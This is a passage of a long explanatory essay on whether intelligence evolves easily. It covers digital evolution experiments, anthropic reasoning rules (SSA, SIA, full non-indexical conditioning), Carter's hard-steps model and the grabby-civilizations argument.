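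The more familiar environment preserved differences between populations because old abilities kept their value there. Populations that were ahead stayed ahead, and those with a long past had less left to gain. When the old rewards disappeared, most of that advantage disappeared too. Life on Earth is probably closer to the first case, since an animal that moves into a new habitat must still breathe, digest and reproduce. If so, an early accident could influence evolution for a very long time. Like the maltose experiment, however, this one measured overall fitness and not whether populations had evolved the same functions.

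A mass extinction tests history in another way, by removing a trait that had already evolved. Yedid (2007), in *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms*, let communities evolve for 100,000 updates and then cut their supply of resources to a hundredth for 5,000 updates. Many of the communities that had evolved EQU lost it. He then restored the resources and let evolution continue for another 100,000 updates. (He published this part of his doctoral thesis with Ofria and Lenski in 2008.)

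After the extinction, EQU was more likely to evolve in communities that had possessed it before, but it often reappeared in lineages whose ancestors had never performed it. Yedid also restarted evolution from survivors descended from the first organisms to perform EQU. Survivors from communities where EQU had not returned were not demonstrably worse at evolving it again than those from communities where it had, so the original failures were at least partly due to chance. Lineages that had kept more of the old machinery through the shortage were more likely to regain EQU. An extinction therefore does not necessarily reset the waiting time to its original length.

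The choice of founder can bias such replays. Escondo and Ferguson compared several ways of choosing one against replays that started from exact copies of whole populations. Restarting from the most common genotype made success look less likely than it was. Restarting from a direct ancestor of the eventual winners made it look more likely, because those ancestors might already carry a rare mutation that had not yet spread. Escondo and Ferguson think Yedid's study and others that trace lineages probably overestimate the chance of success for this reason. A replay of Earth's history that began with our ancestors would have the same bias.

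### Evolved behaviour and learning

A logic function such as EQU is much simpler than thought, but other digital experiments have evolved behaviour. Barton and Zuidema mention Karl Sims's simulated creatures, whose bodies and brains evolved together until they could swim, walk and jump. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved walking machines in simulation, then built them as small robots, which also walked. In Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger developed in the early 1990s, simulated animals controlled by evolving neural networks looked for food, fought and mated.

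Learning is a harder test because an organism has to change its behaviour during its lifetime. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) started with Avida organisms that could neither move nor learn, and placed them in environments with trails of nutrients. The nutrients contained cues about which way to turn, but the organisms had to evolve the ability to sense and use them. Some populations evolved associative learning, in which an organism works out from experience what a cue means. The organisms also evolved an internal system of values that reinforced successful behaviour. Learning built on simple reflexes that had evolved earlier, so it needed an environment that also rewarded those reflexes, much as EQU needed rewards for simpler functions. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) have since used replays to study how earlier mutations made associative learning more likely.

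Other researchers have worked with Markov Brains, evolvable networks of logic gates that could previously adapt only from one generation to the next. *Machine Learned Learning Machines* (2017) added gates that change with feedback during an individual's life. The evolved networks used the results of their own actions as feedback, so they could learn without an external signal of success. Because the researchers supplied these gates, the experiment does not show how long such gates would take to evolve.

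Recent work has looked at how populations become better at evolving. ZME Science reports that in a study led by Luis Zaman at the University of Michigan, Avida organisms lived among red and blue berries, one colour nutritious and the other poisonous, and that these roles could switch. ScienceAlert, which describes what appears to be the same study, says that populations adapted partly through changes in their mutation rates. Higher rates did not necessarily help in any single environment but were useful to populations that faced many different ones. This could matter for waiting times, because a lineage that becomes better at adapting has a rising chance of success, although the study covered only populations coping with two kinds of berry.

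None of these experiments has produced language, cumulative culture or general problem-solving. The most advanced organisms in them can follow a trail and learn what its signs mean, which is less than a crow or an octopus can do. We can infer little about Earth from their failure to go further, and not very much about digital evolution. If a thousand runs of one simulated world, each lasting a million generations, all failed to produce human-like intelligence, we could be 95 percent confident that it would take more than about 330 million generations on average to evolve there, assuming it arises at a constant rate. All the runs would also fail if it could never evolve in that world.

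## Reasoning from a history that had to produce observers

Unlike researchers using Avida, who can count the populations that never evolved EQU, we cannot count the planets where intelligence never evolved. The only known success is our own, which is subject to the observation selection effect. The two best-known rules for reasoning from such evidence, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), can lead to opposite conclusions about whether intelligence evolved quickly on Earth.

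Shulman and Bostrom apply the rules to two extreme hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, human-level intelligence requires extraordinary luck and evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Under both hypotheses, every civilization that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

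### Ten people or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom explain the rules with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are in one of the rooms. You know the set-up but can't see anyone else. How likely is it that the coin landed heads, and how should your answer change when you learn that your room is one of the first ten?

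SSA is the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which here is everyone in the rooms. Before you learn your room number, everyone is in your situation however the coin fell, so heads has probability 1/2. After you learn it, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone in a heads world has such a number but only 1 percent of people in a tails world do.

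SIA adds that, other things equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. Shulman and Bostrom use it together with SSA and call the combination SIA. You multiply the ordinary probability of each world by the number of people in it whose experience is indistinguishable from yours, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Before you learn the number, there are 1,000 such people if the coin landed tails and 10 if it landed heads, so tails is 100 times as likely. Afterwards there are 10 in either case, so heads and tails are equally likely.

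| Probability of heads | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your room number | 50% | 1% |
| After you learn that it is 10 or lower | 99% | 50% |

Learning the number multiplies the odds of heads by 100 under both rules. The rules differ only in their starting odds, and so in whether your existence is itself evidence for tails.

Repeated tosses seem to support SIA. If God tossed the coin a million times, about 99 percent of the people he created would live in tails worlds, as would about half of those in rooms 1 to 10. But SSA gives the same answers here if the reference class includes everyone from all the tosses, so this doesn't settle what to believe about a single toss. Shulman compares the case to a radio show that tosses a coin and phones one random number after heads or 100 after tails. If your phone rings, you should strongly suspect tails. A defender of SSA can reply that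 you would still have existed if the phone hadn't rung, but not if God hadn't created you.

### Applying the rules to evolution

Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence favours neither hypothesis, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. For the same reason, the fact that a transition required for intelligence happened here, such as the origin of life or of neurons, favours neither hypothesis, however improbable the transition was. The dates of the transitions and the abilities of animals such as crows do count as evidence because, as with echolocation, observers could have found something different.

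This neutrality is conditional, because there must be observers somewhere. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) work out the implications in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. If the universe has N suitable sites and each has a chance q of producing observers, the chance that at least one site produces them is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is close to 1 when q is well above 1/N and close to Nq when q is far below it. Our existence is therefore strong evidence against values of q far below 1/N, but it hardly distinguishes between values well above 1/N.

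The observable universe has roughly 10^22 stars. If nothing lay beyond it, the chance that anybody would exist under Hard Intelligence would be about one in 10^978, and SSA would rule out Hard Intelligence too. Someone who uses SSA can take Hard Intelligence seriously only if the universe has something like 10^1000 living planets or more.

Under SIA, the size of the universe doesn't matter in this way. For any number of planets, Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10^1000 times as many civilizations as Hard Intelligence, so its odds rise by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary evidence could hardly make a difference. If biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds after applying SIA would still be 10^976 to one against it.

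### Lateness, silence and simulations

SIA boosts a hypothesis according to how many observers it predicts in our situation, on a planet that took 4.5 billion years, so it does not favour the fastest possible evolution. In the constant-rate model with an expected time of τ, the share of planets that succeed at about time t is proportional to (1/τ)e^(−t/τ). With t at 4.5 billion years, this share is largest when τ is also 4.5 billion years. Civilizations as late as ours would be about 800 times rarer if τ were 450 million years, since nearly all planets would have succeeded earlier, and about 370 times rarer if τ were 4.5 trillion years, since nearly all would fail.

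SSA treats the fast case in much the same way but the slow case differently, because it compares Earth only with other planets that succeed before their habitable window closes. With a window of 5.5 billion years, success at about 4.5 billion years is 1.6 times as common among those planets when τ is 4.5 trillion years as when τ is 4.5 billion.

The absence of visible aliens is another limit. If civilizations were common and spread between stars, one of them would probably have settled Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself known. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, notes that a species expanding at 1 percent of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in about 10 million years. He gives the chance that someone with your memories exists as p·e^(−fpV), where p is the chance that such a person evolves if no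 other species interferes. He assumes that the density of other civilizations is proportional to p. V measures how many opportunities other species have had to evolve and reach us, and f measures how likely they are to do so. The expected number of interfering species is fpV.

Raising p makes us more likely to evolve, but also makes aliens more likely to get here first. The two effects balance when fpV is 1. Neal also considers a single factor within p, such as the chance that multicellular life evolves from single cells. In his example, the average estimate for this factor starts at 0.111. Taking our existence into account raises it to 0.137 without interference, but leaves it at 0.111 when V is 10. SIA can therefore strongly favour a high overall density of civilizations when aliens cannot interfere, yet barely change the estimated probability of a particular transition when they can.

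The lack of visible civilizations around us may instead mean that civilizations rarely spread (a low f). Interstellar travel could be practically impossible, or most civilizations could destroy themselves first. Shulman and Bostrom argue that under SIA, even a 0.1 percent initial credence in such explanations is enough for them to outweigh the view that intelligence is rare, because they allow many civilizations like ours. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) counts only civilizations that arise 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in regions that expanding life has not yet filled.

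These arguments depend on the old, quiet galaxy we see being real. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilizations might create far more simulated people with our experiences than evolution produces. Under SIA, even a small initial credence in this possibility becomes near-certainty that we are simulated. Additional civilizations would then increase the number of observers like us only until civilizations had claimed most of the resources suitable for computing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most of those resources go unused.

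*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) discusses the hypothesis that advanced civilizations are dormant until the far future, when they can compute much more. It suggests that, if so, we may be more likely to be simulations of history than its original participants under either rule, including SSA. A simulated history might still be an accurate copy of a real one, but how late we evolved and the lack of signs of other civilizations would no longer be direct evidence of how often evolution produces intelligence.

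### Is SIA too confident?

The usual objection to SIA is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, in which physicists have two equally plausible theories, one predicting about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other about ten. A philosopher using SIA considers the first theory a trillion times as likely, and would keep believing it after almost any experiment against it, because the chance that the experiment was faulty is far greater than one in a trillion. Infinite worlds make the problem worse, because under SIA anyone who gives even a tiny positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it, as Shulman and Bostrom note.

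Neal replies that the objection conflates two questions, how big the universe is and how densely observers are spread through it. He defends SIA's answer on density using a theory by Marochnik, in which Earth-like planets occur only in a small region of the galaxy that includes the Sun, perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the whole. Under SSA, finding the Sun in that region raises the odds of the theory by a factor of 10 to 100. Under SIA, this increase only cancels the earlier reduction in the theory's odds for predicting fewer observers.

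Neal then imagines that a few plasma beings live in every star. Those in the Sun would have existed whether or not Earth did. They would not treat an Earth-like planet in the special region as evidence for Marochnik's theory, just as finding a fish in an acidic lake doesn't show that the species is absent from other lakes. Neal thinks that humans with the same information should agree with them. Users of SSA can reach agreement by putting both kinds of being in one reference class, but then their conclusions about planets depend on the number of star-beings, which seems irrelevant.

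Whether intelligence evolves easily is a question about density, so Neal's defence applies to it. He is much less confident about the size of the universe, where he finds no good basis for the initial probabilities and no companion observers who would help. But the size of the universe also affects the question about intelligence. In an infinite universe, even Hard Intelligence produces infinitely many civilizations, so counting observers no longer favours either hypothesis. SIA would need another rule for comparing infinite populations to give its factor of 10^1000.

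### Who belongs to the reference class?

A different weakness of SSA is that its answers depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin example contained only people who had learned that they were in rooms 1 to 10, SSA would leave the probability of heads at 50 percent. Bostrom has compared choosing a class to choosing an initial probability. Neal objects that an initial probability expresses a belief about the world and a reference class doesn't, so the choice of class shouldn't affect what we believe about facts.

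Brewer and colleagues answer that the choice of class doesn't matter if the class is large enough for the question. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales but doesn't know how its population compares with that of the United States. If she starts with a flat prior for the Welsh share of their combined population, her birth in Wales raises the probability that Wales is the larger from 1/2 to 3/4. She could also treat herself as a random person from the United Kingdom and North America. The formula then looks different, but when she restates it in terms of proportions, it gives the same evidence about the Welsh share.

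This doesn't remove the problem for the evolution of intelligence. If the reference class included every animal on every planet, then under Hard Intelligence human-like beings would be a vanishingly small share of it, and a random member would almost never be one. Finding that we are human-like would then favour Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of roughly 10^1000, much as SIA does. There may be a reason to leave out crows and worms, since a worm can't ask how it evolved, but SSA is neutral only if the class excludes them.

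### Conditioning on all the evidence

Neal wants to drop both rules and the reference class. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), you condition on everything you know about the world, including irrelevant details such as the name of your kindergarten teacher. Your evidence is that someone with exactly your memories exists, and you leave out the fact that this person is you.

In the coin example, each person has the same tiny chance ε of having your memories. The chance that somebody has them is about 10ε after heads and 1,000ε after tails, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. If the memories include a room number of 10 or lower, only the first ten rooms can contain a match, so heads and tails are equally likely. This reasoning gives the same answers as SIA without using a reference class.

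FNC fails if the universe is so large that somebody with your memories is bound to exist whatever else is true. Tomasik raises this problem for a very large multiverse in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. Neal estimates that a duplicate observer would require a universe larger than the observable one by a factor of about 10 to the power of 30 billion, and he recommends ignoring the problem for now. A universe with 10^1000 living planets would be far too small to cause this problem, so FNC can still compare Hard and Non-hard Intelligence there.

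*Anthropics* objects that FNC is inconsistent over time, because the probability you can expect to hold later differs from the one you hold now. Suppose a universe contains either a few or very many identical copies of you. FNC at first favours neither possibility, since your memories exist in both. As the copies see different random events, each set of memories becomes rarer, and FNC predictably shifts towards the larger number of copies, whatever you see.

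Brewer and colleagues also condition on all the evidence, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Neal because they count "this is me" as part of that evidence and Neal does not. If M observers exist, the chance that one of them is Alice is about εM, and the chance that a random pick from them is Alice is then 1/M. The product is ε for any M of at least one, so the evidence does not favor larger populations. Without the 1/M factor, they calculate, someone who starts with a prior spread evenly across orders of magnitude would be 99.9 percent confident, from her existence alone, that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand, which they consider absurd.

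### Whitmire and the problem of old evidence

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, develops an argument from his 2023 paper that our existence is evidence for an easy origin of life. He is responding to the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that it isn't. On Whitmire's account, Carter gives life on Earth a probability of 1 whether its origin is easy or hard, because we already know that it exists, and evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses can't favour either.

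Whitmire thinks this faces the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. If every known fact has a probability of 1, no known fact can support a theory. Yet astronomers knew about the shift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, and the shift still counted in favour of general relativity. The usual remedy is to ask how probable the fact would have been if we had not known it.

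Whitmire therefore imagines Earth before life began. Life was almost bound to start here if it usually takes far less time than a planet stays habitable, but had less than a one in ten chance if it usually takes far longer. He ignores cases in between because chemistry sets one timescale and the Sun the other, so a close match would be a coincidence. He starts with even odds and, given that life did start here, gets a probability above 91 percent that it starts easily.

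Whitmire is right that old evidence can support a theory, but the selection effect doesn't depend on the evidence being old. Suppose a million people each toss a coin three times, all using the same type of coin, and only those who get three heads may phone you. Before the phone rings, you know that any caller will report three heads, whether or not the coins are fair. Similarly, we could have predicted before looking that any observers would find life in their planet's past.

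Whitmire's closest analogy is human conception. A couple has an 85 percent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it. If half of couples use it, your existence makes it 99 percent likely that your parents did not. This is correct under SSA as well, because 99 percent of the children in that world have such parents. But the analogy compares couples within one world, while Whitmire takes the timescale for the origin of life to be the same on all Earth-like planets. The right parallel is between a world where conception is easy for everyone and one where it is hard for everyone. Whitmire also gives a version like this, but under SSA your existence is then not evidence for either world, since all the children in both were conceived.

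Neal's star-beings, who would live in the Sun whether or not life arose on Earth and who watched Earth before life began, could use Whitmire's probabilities unchanged. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) give different answers about whether humans should agree with these beings, so by treating the probabilities as ours too, Whitmire in effect adopts SIA. He mentions SIA as a possible further reason to expect that life originates easily, but adding it to his calculation would count our existence as evidence twice.

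Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, build on Whitmire but use weaker evidence, namely that the observable universe contains at least one communicating civilization. If the expected number is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). This chance is below 5 percent when n is under 0.051, so they exclude those values at 95 percent confidence. They acknowledge that the old-evidence premise is disputed, but the limit hardly depends on it, since SSA also requires at least one observer. The limit is very weak, at about one civilization per 4 × 10^23 stars, and it assumes that only the observable universe counts. If the whole universe were a trillion times larger and all of it counted, the limit per star would fall by the same factor.

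### Conclusions that hold under both rules

If the Earth we observe is real, human-like intelligence usually takes much longer than a few hundred million years to evolve on planets like it. Otherwise, our late arrival would be very unusual under both SSA and SIA. Both rules also count against the view that evolving brains like those of crows and octopuses from simple nervous systems is extremely difficult. SIA does so almost regardless of the evidence, while SSA does so because such brains evolved in several lineages. In a finite universe, both rules also exclude the possibility that the chance of human-like intelligence evolving on a suitable planet is far below one divided by the number of such planets.

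SSA and SIA give different answers about the transitions for which we have only one example, including the origin of life, the first neurons and the step from clever animals to humans. Under SSA, any of these could have been extraordinarily lucky, and Shulman notes that the evidence changes the odds too little to outweigh a strong initial opinion. SIA almost rules out such luck unless something else limits the number of observers like us. For a single step, SIA favours an expected time of about 4.5 billion years, which would make Earth about average. SSA allows an expected time of trillions of years, which would make Earth one of the fastest planets to produce observers.

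## The hard-steps model: what the lateness of humans implies

Brandon Carter, the physicist Whitmire was answering, inferred from how late humans appeared that intelligence probably evolved exceptionally fast on Earth. He first proposed his anthropic principle as a warning to astronomers, who can observe the universe only from places where observers can live. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) extended the warning to biologists, who may misread the history of life if they ignore the limits the Sun sets on it.

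### Carter's three cases

Carter compared the time observers typically need to evolve on a planet like Earth, the time they took here, and the lifetime of the Sun. The typical time depends on chemistry, mutation and selection, while the Sun's lifetime depends on how fast it burns hydrogen. These processes are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect the two times to be similar. The typical time might be a million years or 10^50 years. Carter therefore thought it very likely that the typical time is either far shorter or far longer than the Sun's lifetime.

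If intelligence typically evolved in far less time than a star lasts, observers would usually appear while their star was young. Slides from the research institute MIRI give the hypothetical example of intelligence arising in the first 1 percent of Earth's habitable period. Such an early arrival would be very likely if intelligence evolves very easily and very unlikely if it is hard to evolve. Humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through that period, so Carter could largely rule out a typical time far shorter than the star's lifetime.

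If intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star allows, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them fairly late. Those observers would find, as we do, that their evolution had taken about as long as their star allowed. Carter concluded that we are among these rare, late observers.

The argument has two weak points. Carter dismissed a close match because it would be a coincidence, but a planet where the typical time equalled the habitable window would look much the same to its inhabitants. How unlikely the match is depends on how widely we spread our initial guesses in a Bayesian estimate of the rates. The argument also relies on SSA. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) takes the reference class to be comparable observers throughout the universe's history. Someone who uses SIA instead would still favour a typical time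 of a few billion years.

### Why hard steps are evenly spaced

Carter's model assumes that intelligence requires n hard steps. In the simplest version, the steps must happen in a fixed order, and each has a constant chance of happening per unit of time once the previous step is complete. Let L be the length of the habitable window and α the expected time for a step, which is much longer than L.

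As in the earlier constant-rate model, a single step happens within a time t with probability 1 − e^(−t/α). When t is much shorter than α, this is almost exactly t/α. For two steps, multiplying their chances gives t²/(α₁α₂), but in half of those cases they would happen in the wrong order, so the chance is half as large. For n steps it is

P(t) ≈ t^n / (n! × α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

With five hard steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance of success by 2^5, or 32. The factor n! is the number of orders in which n steps could occur. Feoli and Rampone point out in *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* that multiplying the separate chances overestimates the result when each step depends on the one before.

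Among planets that complete all n steps before the window closes, the share that have finished by time t is P(t)/P(L) = (t/L)^n. The n! and all the expected times cancel, so the dates of success don't depend on how hard the steps were. On average, the last step comes at nL/(n+1), leaving L/(n+1) before the window closes.

A step this slow is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window, so the n steps of a successful history are like n points dropped at random on a line of length L. Dropping n+1 points at random on a circle of circumference L and cutting it open at one of them gives the same arrangement. By symmetry, the n+1 arcs between the points have the same average length, L/(n+1), so step k falls on average at kL/(n+1).

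With five hard steps and a window of 5.6 billion years, the gaps average 0.93 billion years. The gaps in any one history can be far from equal, because each has a standard deviation of 0.79 billion years, almost as large as the average. The uneven gaps in Earth's history are therefore no great problem for the model.

The result also holds under many changes to the assumptions. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a fixed delay shortens the time available for hard steps. A step that a planet gets only one chance to complete reduces the number of successes but doesn't change when they happen. According to the blog post *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous has extended the even-spacing result to branching trees of possible routes. So if Sagan was right that there are many routes to intelligence, success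 becomes more likely, but the hard steps on the route a planet takes should still be spaced in the same way.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous, typically six or seven, and each would normally take much longer than a human lifetime to occur in any particular cell. About 40 percent of people still develop cancer because the body has some 30 trillion cells. Hanson and colleagues report that the predicted power law in the timing of cancers has been confirmed. This is good evidence for the mathematics, but cancer researchers can also study people who never get the disease, and there are no data on planets where intelligence never evolved.

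### Picking five locks in an hour

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) illustrates the effect of looking only at successes by imagining a person who has one hour to pick five locks. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, and the person tries combinations at random without remembering earlier attempts.

| Lock | Usual expected time | Average time when all five are open within the hour |
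|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| Two dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Time left over | | 0.24 hours |

Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take roughly their usual time, so someone who heard only about those attempts could still tell which locks were easy. The four-dial and five-dial locks take the same time, although the five-dial lock normally takes ten times as long. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about as long as these two in a successful attempt.

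For the same reason, the roughly two billion years between the first cells and the first eukaryotes don't show that this step was harder than the one from the first animals to humans. Both could be hard steps, and either could be a million times harder than the other.

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, applies the hard-steps model to the early origin of life, which Sagan took as a sign that life starts easily. Suppose life took 0.4 billion years to appear in a window of 5.6 billion. If the origin of life were the only hard step, it would happen that early on about 7 percent of successful planets. If it were the first of six hard steps, it would happen that early on about 36 percent, because planets where life starts late rarely have time for the other five. Sagan's inference is therefore weakest if later transitions were also hard.

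### From one hard step to twelve

The expected times cancel out of the model, but the more hard steps there are, the closer to the end of the window observers should appear. If the window has length L and the time left is about L/(n+1), then n, the number of hard steps, is about L divided by the time left, minus 1.

In 1983 Carter took the window to be the Sun's hydrogen-burning lifetime of about 10 billion years, of which roughly half remained. That suggested one hard step, or at most two, though Feoli and Rampone note that he had earlier been inclined to expect a very large number. Climate research later cut the estimate of the time remaining to about one billion years, which raised the estimated number of steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues trace the change from Carter's one or two steps to Andrew Watson's best fit of four, Carter's later five or six, and David Waltham's finding that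 up to 12 fall within a 95 percent confidence interval.

The table shows how much the estimate of remaining habitability matters. Both percentage columns give the share of successful planets on which observers would appear within 4.5 billion years, the time humans are assumed to have taken.

| Hard steps | Average time left in a 5.6 Gyr window | This early, with 1.1 Gyr left | This early, with 5.5 Gyr left |
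|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 Gyr | 80% | 45% |
| 2 | 1.9 Gyr | 65% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.1 Gyr | 42% | 4% |
| 7 | 0.7 Gyr | 22% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 0.4 Gyr | 7% | 0.007% |

With seven steps and 1.1 billion years left, the chance of humans arriving at least this early is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 0.216. Shulman and Bostrom give Hanson's figure as 21 percent. Our timing would therefore be unremarkable with seven steps, whereas in Carter's original window it would have been very early. Four steps give an average remaining time closest to Earth's, but a single step is not ruled out, since one successful planet in five would then have as little time left as Earth.

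Carter could not settle on five or six steps from the remaining time alone, so he also used the fossil record. Following the palaeontologist J. William Schopf, he listed the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, eukaryotes at least 1.8 and perhaps 2.5 billion years ago, sex about 1.2 billion years ago, large animals about 0.6 billion years ago, and human civilization. The gaps between the dated steps range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years.

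The origin of life is hard to fit into this model because it seems to have happened too soon after Earth became habitable. Carter liked a suggestion by the physicist Paul Davies that life began on Mars, where conditions may have been suitable earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites. That would allow six hard steps, compared with five if life began on Earth. Carter also names observations that could prove him wrong. If photosynthetic life turned out to be common on other planets, the second step on his list would not be hard, and if Earth had two billion years or more left, two hard steps would fit better than five or six.

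The spacing of the events is modest evidence at best for several hard steps. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson argues that it is strong evidence, since without hard steps it would be a remarkable coincidence for the typical gap to match the time remaining. But the match depends on which events people choose to list. Adding nervous systems and land animals would shorten the average gap, and leaving out sex would lengthen it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also cite an estimate that multicellular life originated more than 40 times, so only the further step to complex animals is a good candidate for a hard step. Slow changes in the environment could also have set the dates.

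Estimates of n from a single gap are very unstable. Using a window of 5.4 billion years, Hanson and colleagues get 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion years remaining, but 12.5 from the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. Life could plausibly have taken 0.2 to 0.8 billion years to appear, and that range alone gives estimates from about 6 to 26 steps. Estimates based on the origin of life also assume that it was a hard step. If it was easy, its date is not evidence of how many hard steps there were.

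Predictable delays lower the estimated number of hard steps. If a slow build-up of oxygen, for example, delayed the hard steps for two billion of the past 4.5 billion years, only 3.6 billion years of the window are available for them. With 1.1 billion of those years still to come, the best fit falls from about four steps to between two and three.

### Limits on luck in the past

Even a rough value of n limits when the hard steps could have happened. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one has only just happened. The other six fall at random over 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them falls in the last 6 million is about 0.8 percent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has probably happened since the split. There may have been none, if the last hard step came earlier and the rest of human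 evolution was comparatively easy.

Longer periods are more likely to contain hard steps. On the same assumptions, the roughly 560 million years since the common ancestor of humans and octopuses have about a 55 percent chance of containing at least one hard step besides the last, but only a 3 percent chance of containing three or more. The model therefore makes it unlikely that the evolution of brains required many improbable steps, but it doesn't rule out some.

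The 1.1 billion years Earth has left also count against the idea that evolution here went unusually fast throughout, with hundreds of separate transitions each happening against the odds. With 100 hard steps, observers would have that much time left on only about three successful planets in 10 billion. With 1,000, they would have less than 6 million years left on average. So if the model is right, luck was confined to a handful of transitions, and between them evolution proceeded at roughly its ordinary speed.

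The limit applies only to transitions that are hard because they usually take a very long time. Early nervous systems might have come in several kinds, only one of which could evolve into a human-like brain, and whichever appeared first might have kept out the rest. Most planets might then quickly and permanently lose the chance to produce human-like intelligence, and those that succeeded would show no unusual delay. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to such dead ends and to catastrophes that undo a transition.

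The model sets no upper limit on the expected time. If there are five hard steps, each with an expected time of 50 billion years, the total is 250 billion years, and about one planet in 7.5 million succeeds within 5.6 billion years. If each step took 500 billion years instead, the total would be 2.5 trillion, and only about one planet in 700 billion would succeed in that window. The successful planets would have almost identical histories in both cases, so we could not tell which was right even from a perfect record of Earth's past.

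Feoli and Rampone try to extend the calculation to other planets by asking when the first of many civilizations appears. If 1,000 planets formed together and each completed five hard steps within 5.6 billion years, the first would finish after only about 1.3 billion years on average. But we have no evidence that humans were first. A civilization picked at random from the thousand would still take about 4.7 billion years, as Carter's formula predicts.

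### Early in the universe

Humans look late in Earth's habitable window but early in the history of the universe. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times as long, and their planets might stay habitable for much longer than Earth. Under the t^n rule with six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for 56 billion years would have a million times Earth's chance of producing intelligence, provided the steps were slow even on that timescale. If intelligence did evolve there, it would appear after 48 billion years on average, whereas the universe is 13.8 billion years old.

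Hanson and colleagues calculated when civilizations should arise, allowing for changes in the rate of star formation, the lifetimes of stars, and nearby explosions that would have sterilized many early planets. They found that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put humans in roughly the earliest tenth of advanced life.

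Planets around small, long-lived stars may be bad places for life. They often keep one side permanently facing the star, are exposed to violent flares and may lose their atmospheres. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict from their model that planets around M dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, are uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues reply that the power law favours long lifetimes so strongly that small stars would have to be excluded almost entirely, not just treated as less suitable. That assumes intelligence can only evolve in conditions much like Earth's. Worlds covered by ocean, for example, would avoid many of these problems.

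Their own explanation is a deadline set by other civilizations. Some civilizations, which they call grabby, expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent independent civilizations from arising there. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no untouched space remains for new ones to evolve in. Any civilization that evolves in an apparently empty region must therefore do so before the deadline, even if its star will shine for another trillion years.

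One of the model's three parameters is the power n in the t^n rule, which Hanson and colleagues take from estimates of the number of hard steps on Earth, using 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. Another is the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, which they set by treating humanity's date as typical of those civilizations' starting dates. They argue that this works even if humans never become grabby, just as you can judge a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, even if you never do.

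Hanson and colleagues estimate the third parameter, the speed of expansion, from the absence of any visibly altered region in the sky. Slowly expanding civilizations would be visible long before they arrived, but those expanding at near the speed of light would reach us soon after their light did, so most places from which we could see them would already be under their control. Hanson and colleagues infer that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume now, and could meet our descendants in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

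On this account, grabby civilizations start in only about one in a million galaxies, or one for every 100 trillion stars, assuming an average of 100 million stars per galaxy. Human-like intelligence could be much more common if few civilizations expand. But with six hard steps, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations, which don't expand, for each grabby one before we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one there now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million if each lasted a million years.

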